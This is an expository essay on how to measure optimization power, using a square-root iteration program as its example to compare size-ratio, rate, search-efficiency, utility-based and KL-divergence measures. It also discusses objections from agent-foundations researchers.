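The local rate is a property of the dynamics and, unlike the size ratio, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we again record the cube of the estimate. Near √2, an error of e in the estimate becomes an error of about 6e in the cube. The factor of 6 is the same before and after each step, so each step still multiplies the error by 0.984. For the same reason, any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse near the target leaves the rate unchanged. The rate does depend on the unit of time, which has no effect on the size ratio.

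| Quantity | Recording x³ instead of x | Counting time in blocks of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the error shrinks | stays at 0.984 | 0.984 becomes 0.85 |
| Size ratio | 10.1 becomes 16.5 bits | no change |
| Hitting time from a start of 1.0 | no change | 260 becomes 26 |
| Average hitting time for starts from 0 to √2 | 350 becomes 230 | 350 becomes 35 |

The hitting time in the third row stays the same when the coordinates change only if the target remains the same set of states. A tolerance of 0.01 in the cube would be a stricter target. The average changes because spreading the starting points evenly over the cubes puts fewer of them near zero, where the program is slow.

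With a deadline, the size ratio does depend on speed, because a faster computer can enlarge the basin without any change to the code.

### Bits per unit time

The simplest measure combining the amount of optimization with its speed is the number of bits gained per unit time, which Altair's *Draft* and Dovetail's *Optimization* both call optimization power.

To apply this measure to the square-root program, we can rank estimates by how close they are to √2 and spread the default distribution evenly over the basin, which is 22.4 long. An estimate at distance d from √2, where d is at most √2, then scores log₂(22.4 ÷ 2d) bits. A run that starts at 1.0 gains 5.4 bits by the time it reaches the target, so its power is 0.020 bits per step. A run that starts at 0.001 gains 7.1 bits but takes many more steps, so its power is only 0.006 bits per step.

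The average also doesn't show when a run gains its bits. The run from 0.001 gains about a thousandth of a bit in its first 100 steps and 2.3 bits in the last 100 before it reaches the target. Close to √2, the power settles at 1 bit per 43 steps, which is the local rate expressed in bits. Recording the cube would change the total score but not this final power.

With more than one variable, however, the power also depends on the number of variables. If every distance halves in 43 steps, a ten-dimensional system gains 10 bits in those steps while a one-dimensional system gains 1, even though both approach their targets at the same rate.

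*Draft* recommends looking at the whole curve of optimization over time, and sketches three shapes. One rises exponentially, one gets worse before it overtakes the first, and one stays low for a long time and then shoots up. Altair compares the second to investment and suggests that it could indicate an agent, since an agent may accept a worse state now for a better one later. This shape can't be strong evidence of an agent by itself, because Broda and colleagues' pair of linear equations also gets worse first, without planning ahead. Similarly, the square-root program starts at 0.001 and makes almost no progress for hundreds of steps before it speeds up, and it doesn't plan ahead either.

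### Comparing a system with blind search

Another approach is to ask how much longer the same job would take by chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose this as a measure of biological intelligence, which they call search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

K compares how much time, energy or other resource a system's moves use up with how much would be used by chance. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means it uses ten times less. K depends on the ratio of the two amounts, so the unit of time cancels.

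If the blind search draws states independently from the default distribution, the number of draws it needs on average is the size of the whole space divided by the size of the target, or 2 raised to the number of Yudkowsky's bits. For the square-root program on the interval from −√502 to √502, that is about 2,240 draws. The program takes 260 steps from 1.0, so if a draw counts the same as a step, K is log₁₀(2,240 ÷ 260), or 0.9. Letting the blind search range from −1,000 to 1,000 raises K to 2.6, although the program hasn't changed.

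Chis-Ciure and Levin work through two biological cases. The first is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate how long a blind search would take from measurements of cells wandering at random, which spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

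The paper acknowledges that another standard formula for the random walk halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The 100 seconds used for the amoeba's journey affects K more. Elsewhere in the paper, the amoeba moves by extending projections about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. At that pace, the journey would take about 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5.

K also depends on the distance to be covered, because the time for a random walk grows with the square of the distance, while the time for a directed crawl grows in proportion to it. If the signal were detectable from ten times as far away, K would go up by 1 for the same crawling ability. This weakens Chis-Ciure and Levin's claim that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task.

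Chis-Ciure and Levin's second case is a flatworm that loses its head in a solution of barium chloride and grows a new one that tolerates barium, all within 37 days. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts differ in activity in the new head. They suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these transcripts, which allows 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations, and imagine 100,000 stem cells each trying one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

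That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the worm needs ten genes. If five were enough, K would be 8.6, and if it needed twenty, K would be about 44. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline conservative but offer no evidence for ten rather than five.

The baseline also assumes that a combination is useless until all ten changes are right. If each change helped a little by itself, a search that kept any improvement could look for them one at a time. Ten searches among 2,700 candidates would take 27,000 trials, which 100,000 cells could complete in a single round of 30 hours. This search is very simple, though not blind because it builds on earlier results, and on these assumptions it would be faster than the worm.

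The paper concedes that "K is only as good as the null model" but argues that K is useful because it makes researchers state which null model they chose. That is a good reason to report K with its baseline, but it doesn't justify ranking the flatworm nineteen orders of magnitude above the amoeba. The amoeba's baseline is a random walk based on measured cell movement, while the flatworm's is a count of hypothetical gene combinations.

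## Comparing systems when the measures disagree

Raising the square-root program's step size from 0.001 to 0.01 makes it better by some measures and worse by others.

| Measure | Step size 0.001 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Size ratio, with a tolerance of 0.01 | 10.1 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Steps for a small error to halve | 43 | 4 |
| Steps from 1.0 to the target | 260 | 25 |
| Smallest fatal kick | 1.41 | 1.41 |
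| Chance of returning after a random kick of up to 5 either way | 64% | 52% |
| Largest steady nudge to the left it withstands, per step | 0.0044 | 0.044 |

With the larger steps, the program corrects small errors about eleven times as fast and withstands a steady nudge ten times as strong. But each root's basin is less than a third as long, so the program recovers from fewer large kicks. After a kick of 5 to the right, for example, the small-step version returns to √2, while the large-step version jumps across zero and settles at −√2. The smallest kick that prevents recovery is the same for both versions, because an estimate of zero stays at zero whatever the step size.

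Neither version is the stronger optimizer on every measure. The larger steps are better if the program always starts near 1, and the smaller steps are better if it may start at 15.

### Ranking with and without a single score

We can still rank one system above another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. This settles some cases, such as the comparison between step sizes of 0.0625 and 0.1. At 0.0625, the derivative of the program's rule at √2 is zero, so a small error almost disappears in one step, while at 0.1 each step leaves 60 percent of the error. The smaller step size also gives a longer basin (3.2 against 2.6), and its smallest fatal kick is larger (1.04 against 0.71), so it is better on all three measures.

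The ranking disappears if we add the largest steady nudge to the left that the program withstands as a measure, because this is 0.44 per step at the larger step size and only 0.27 at the smaller. An extra measure can undo a ranking, but it can never settle a disagreement between existing measures. With six unrelated measures, one system would dominate the other in only one of every 32 randomly chosen pairs, on average.

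Counting wins doesn't settle which system optimizes more strongly, because the count depends on which measures are listed. In the table, the large-step version wins three rows and loses two, but two of its wins are measures of speed. Listing several measures of basin size instead would reverse the count.

A weighted score ranks every pair, but someone has to choose the weights and the form of the score. Suppose the score is the bits minus the halving time. If we count time in steps, the large-step version wins, with 8.5 − 4 against 10.1 − 43. If we count in thousands of steps, the small-step version wins, with about 10.1 against 8.5.

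Using the logarithm of speed avoids this, because a new unit of time then adds the same amount to both scores:

score = bits + w × log₂(1 ÷ halving time)

The weight w is the number of doublings of basin size that count as much as one doubling of speed. The large-step version loses 1.6 bits of basin size and gains 3.4 doublings of speed, so it wins if w is above about 0.48. If we measure sets by length in x³, the loss grows to 4.9 bits, and the large-step version wins only if w is above 1.4. At w = 1, the winner therefore depends on whether we record the estimate or its cube.

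Philosophers have studied the general problem of combining several dimensions into one ranking. A dimension may have only an order, as in Yudkowsky's preference orderings, or it may also have meaningful differences, as temperatures in Celsius do, or meaningful ratios, as lengths do. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that when an overall ranking combines dimensions of different kinds, it can't satisfy a set of plausible conditions, one of which is that it should depend only on how the alternatives fare on each dimension. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, so overall comparisons may still be possible. But they don't defend a particular method for making them, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept.

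A weighted score can still have a practical justification. A factory manager who knows the cost of a second of delay and of a failed run can calculate the weights from them. Without such costs, the weights reflect a preference, and reporting the measures separately gives the reader more information.

### What a score based on utility would have to be

Perhaps we could avoid combining measures by finding a better single one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that, unlike Yudkowsky's, accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. It uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, called its expected utility.

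One attempt measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. It then calculates what share of the default distribution's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and converts that share into bits. If three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.8 bits.

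However, the score depends on outcomes that have no chance of occurring, and it shouldn't. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the three possible outcomes become almost equally valuable by comparison, so the best outcome's share falls to about a third and the score rises to 1.6 bits. The post claims that a bad enough impossible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under its own formula the score approaches Yudkowsky's plain bits.

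Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote the post, then tried a more systematic approach later in 2023. They listed conditions for a score that depends on the default distribution, the distribution an action achieves, and a utility function:

- Small changes in any of these change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
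- Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where it was by default.
- Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
- If chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chances.

The second and third conditions exist because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. In 2012, Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current size. Adding 100 to every utility would make the same improvement look much smaller, which violates the third condition. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird".

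MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the first six conditions allow only one kind of score:

score = (expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) ÷ scale

The scale is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. The proof goes as follows:

1. By the averaging condition, an action's score is the average of a score for each outcome, weighted by how likely the action makes that outcome.
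2. The outcome scores assign a number to every outcome, so they are themselves a utility function.
3. Since a higher expected utility always means a higher score, this function ranks every gamble exactly as the original one does.
4. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank every gamble alike can differ only in their unit and zero.
5. The default has to score zero, which fixes the zero and leaves only the unit, or scale, to choose.

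So the score is expected utility in different units. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't find that interesting, though they say a cleverly chosen scale might make it interesting. They call the result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions.

The argument works with one small repair to the statement, which is to exclude complete indifference between outcomes. Without that exclusion, the first two conditions contradict the fifth. If we shrink all the utilities towards zero, the second condition keeps the score fixed, while the first forces it towards zero, the score for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes.

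Yudkowsky's measure is an exception because it violates several of the conditions. For example, if three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default, a system that always gets the middle one scores 0.58 bits. A system that has an even chance of getting the best or the worst outcome scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

A reader questioned whether the fourth and fifth conditions are reasonable. Someone who wants to maximize income might earn more from a menial job than from successfully robbing a person at gunpoint. Under these conditions, the job then scores higher even if the robbery was harder. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Difficulty and usefulness both seem legitimate to measure, but they are different, and a measure of difficulty need not meet the fifth condition.

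### Garrabrant's alternative

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the averaging condition. He first measures how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. He then defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did.

An action that changes a lot for little benefit therefore gets little credit, because a smaller disturbance would have achieved the same benefit. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the size of the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its default level.

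For the disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p, q) = sum over all outcomes of p × log₂(p ÷ q)

Here p is an outcome's default probability and q is its probability in the changed distribution. In the earlier example, the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy by default. Because there are only two outcomes, the smallest disturbance that does as well as a robot is the one the robot causes. A robot that tidies the room half the time scores 0.99 bits, one that succeeds 99 percent of the time scores 6.6 bits, and one that never fails scores infinitely many bits.

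The divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping p and q changes these scores to 4.5, 10.8 and 11 bits. The 11 bits for certain success agree with Yudkowsky's measure. Anyone using Garrabrant's idea has to choose the direction of the divergence as well as a default.

The measure meets the other five conditions but breaks the averaging condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to switch on the 99 percent robot. The average of 6.6 bits and zero is 3.3 bits, but the original version of the measure gives the coin toss only 0.98 bits. Without averaging, we can no longer calculate an action's score from the scores of single outcomes. This is a drawback for anyone who wanted optimization to work like information, where each message has an amount of information and a source has the average over its messages.

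None of this settles which basin-based measure to use. The six conditions concern only a default, a result and a utility function, not the time taken or what would have happened after a perturbation. Both versions of the square-root program are certain to reach the target if they start at 1.0 and have enough time. If their default and utilities are also the same, any score based only on these inputs must rate them equal, although they differ on five of the six measures in the table. The size ratio also wasn't designed to meet these conditions, since it compares two sets and doesn't measure how good the target is.

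### Objections to measuring outcomes

All the measures so far depend on what a system does, or would do after a disturbance, and not on how it works inside, so some very simple systems score highly. Ramana Kumar gave the example of adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, which seems to make the galaxy a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. Flint accepted this and added that a large planet pulling in smaller ones would count too. The metal bar that evens out its temperature can seem more robust than an AI, because losing a small piece doesn't stop the bar but might disable the AI.

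Flint replied that a black hole, like a ball rolling downhill, optimizes in his sense but doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles. He conceded that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency. His answer is reasonable if we use the numbers only to grade a tendency towards a stated target, but it means we can't use a high score as evidence of intelligence. The person who gave the metal bar example also wanted a grade for how interesting the optimization is, but nobody in the discussion proposed a way to calculate one.

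Another objection is that Yudkowsky's measure can assign high optimization power to reaching easy goals. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the first. It also gives enormous optimization power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. The same commenter made a similar point about helpful surroundings by comparing getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert.

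Altair replied that optimization is something a whole system does. On this view, the bits for the first button are credited to the person, the button and whatever machinery it sets off together. If one part seems responsible, we can separate it and ask how well it would optimize in other surroundings. A suitable default distribution also helps isolate that part's contribution. If we compare the person with someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, choosing the better one counts as 1 bit of optimization, however good the resulting world is, and the remaining bits are due to whoever built the machine.

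This reply works when we can say what the person might have done instead, but it doesn't make every pair of systems comparable. Another commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one, and asked whether a measure should rate them equal because they are the same or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The commenter concluded that we should compare only agents with the same goal. MacDermott thought the first agent probably did have more optimization power, but agreed that comparisons across goals can be unfair. His answer is right for a measure of whole systems, but to compare the agents themselves, we would have to give both the same tasks in the same surroundings.

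Kosoy objected mainly that Flint's definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any universe in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She argued that without this condition, a theory meant for the risks of AI would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

We can partly meet her objection by including the surroundings in the state. Suppose a robot has to stand at whichever of eight doors has a parcel behind it. There are 64 combinations of robot and parcel positions. One robot always goes to door 3, while another checks each door until it finds the parcel. The robot that searches ends up at the parcel's door from all 64 combinations, so its basin has 64 combinations and its target has 8, which gives 3 bits. The robot that always goes to door 3 ends up at the parcel's door only when the parcel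 is behind door 3, so its basin has 8 combinations and its target has 1, which also gives 3 bits.

The size ratio doesn't show the difference here because the basin and the target shrink together. The basin's share of the whole space does show it, at 100 percent for the robot that checks and 12.5 percent for the other, so a report should give this share alongside the ratio. But a system can succeed in many surroundings without learning. A ball rolls to the lowest point of any smooth bowl without learning anything about the bowl's shape. To detect learning, we would have to test whether the system does better on later attempts because of what happened on earlier ones, and none of these measures tests that.

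The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the examples of the rock in the box and the off switch. He preferred to define optimization in terms of computation, such as planning, because he thought it better to be "vaguely right than precisely wrong".

If we replaced the square-root program with a table that lists the next estimate for every possible current one, the table would have the same basin, take the same number of steps and respond the same way to every perturbation of the estimate, although it does no calculation. Disturbing the internal parts would distinguish the table from the program. Corrupting one entry in the table affects only runs that reach that entry, while corrupting the program's step size affects every run.

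In a related discussion about goals, another researcher argued that knowing how a system would behave in every situation would be enough to predict it, but granted that nobody could collect that knowledge and that looking inside the system is the practical way to predict its behaviour in new situations. This seems the best reply to Ngo. Internal structure is valuable evidence about behaviour outside the tested range, but we still need outcome measures to check whether a system that appears to plan ever reaches its goal.

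Looking inside a system might not give an objective answer either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems with attempts to find goals in behaviour and in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For the measures here, the observer does choose the target and the way of assigning sizes. But once the observer has stated these choices, other people can repeat the calculation and should get the same result.

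### What to report

For that to be possible, the observer has to state every choice that affects the numbers. A complete report on the square-root program might look like this:

| What to state | Entry for the square-root program |
|---|---|
| Variables and rule | the estimate x, with a step size of 0.001 and no stopping rule |
| Target and tolerance | within 0.01 of √2, and staying there |
| Time limit | 3,000 steps |
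| Measure | length in x |
| Perturbations and how we select them | one kick to x from √2, either random, with every value from 5 left to 5 right equally likely, or the smallest that prevents a return |
| Sampling error | none, because we can calculate the basin; with 500 random kicks, a standard error of 2 percentage points |
| Size ratio | 10.1 bits |
| Return after random kicks | 64% |
| Smallest fatal kick | 1.41, to the left |
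| Local rate | a small error halves in 43 steps |

The row on perturbations has to cover both the average and the worst case. For a larger system, it should also list the variables that nobody disturbed. If the smallest fatal perturbation comes from a search, the report should label it an upper bound and describe the search.

To compare two systems, we need to use the same target, time limit, measure and perturbations for both. If the results come from sampling, it also helps to publish the starting state and outcome of every run. Someone who prefers another measure can then reweight the runs and recalculate the basin's share without running either system again, as long as the original samples cover the states that have weight under the new measure.
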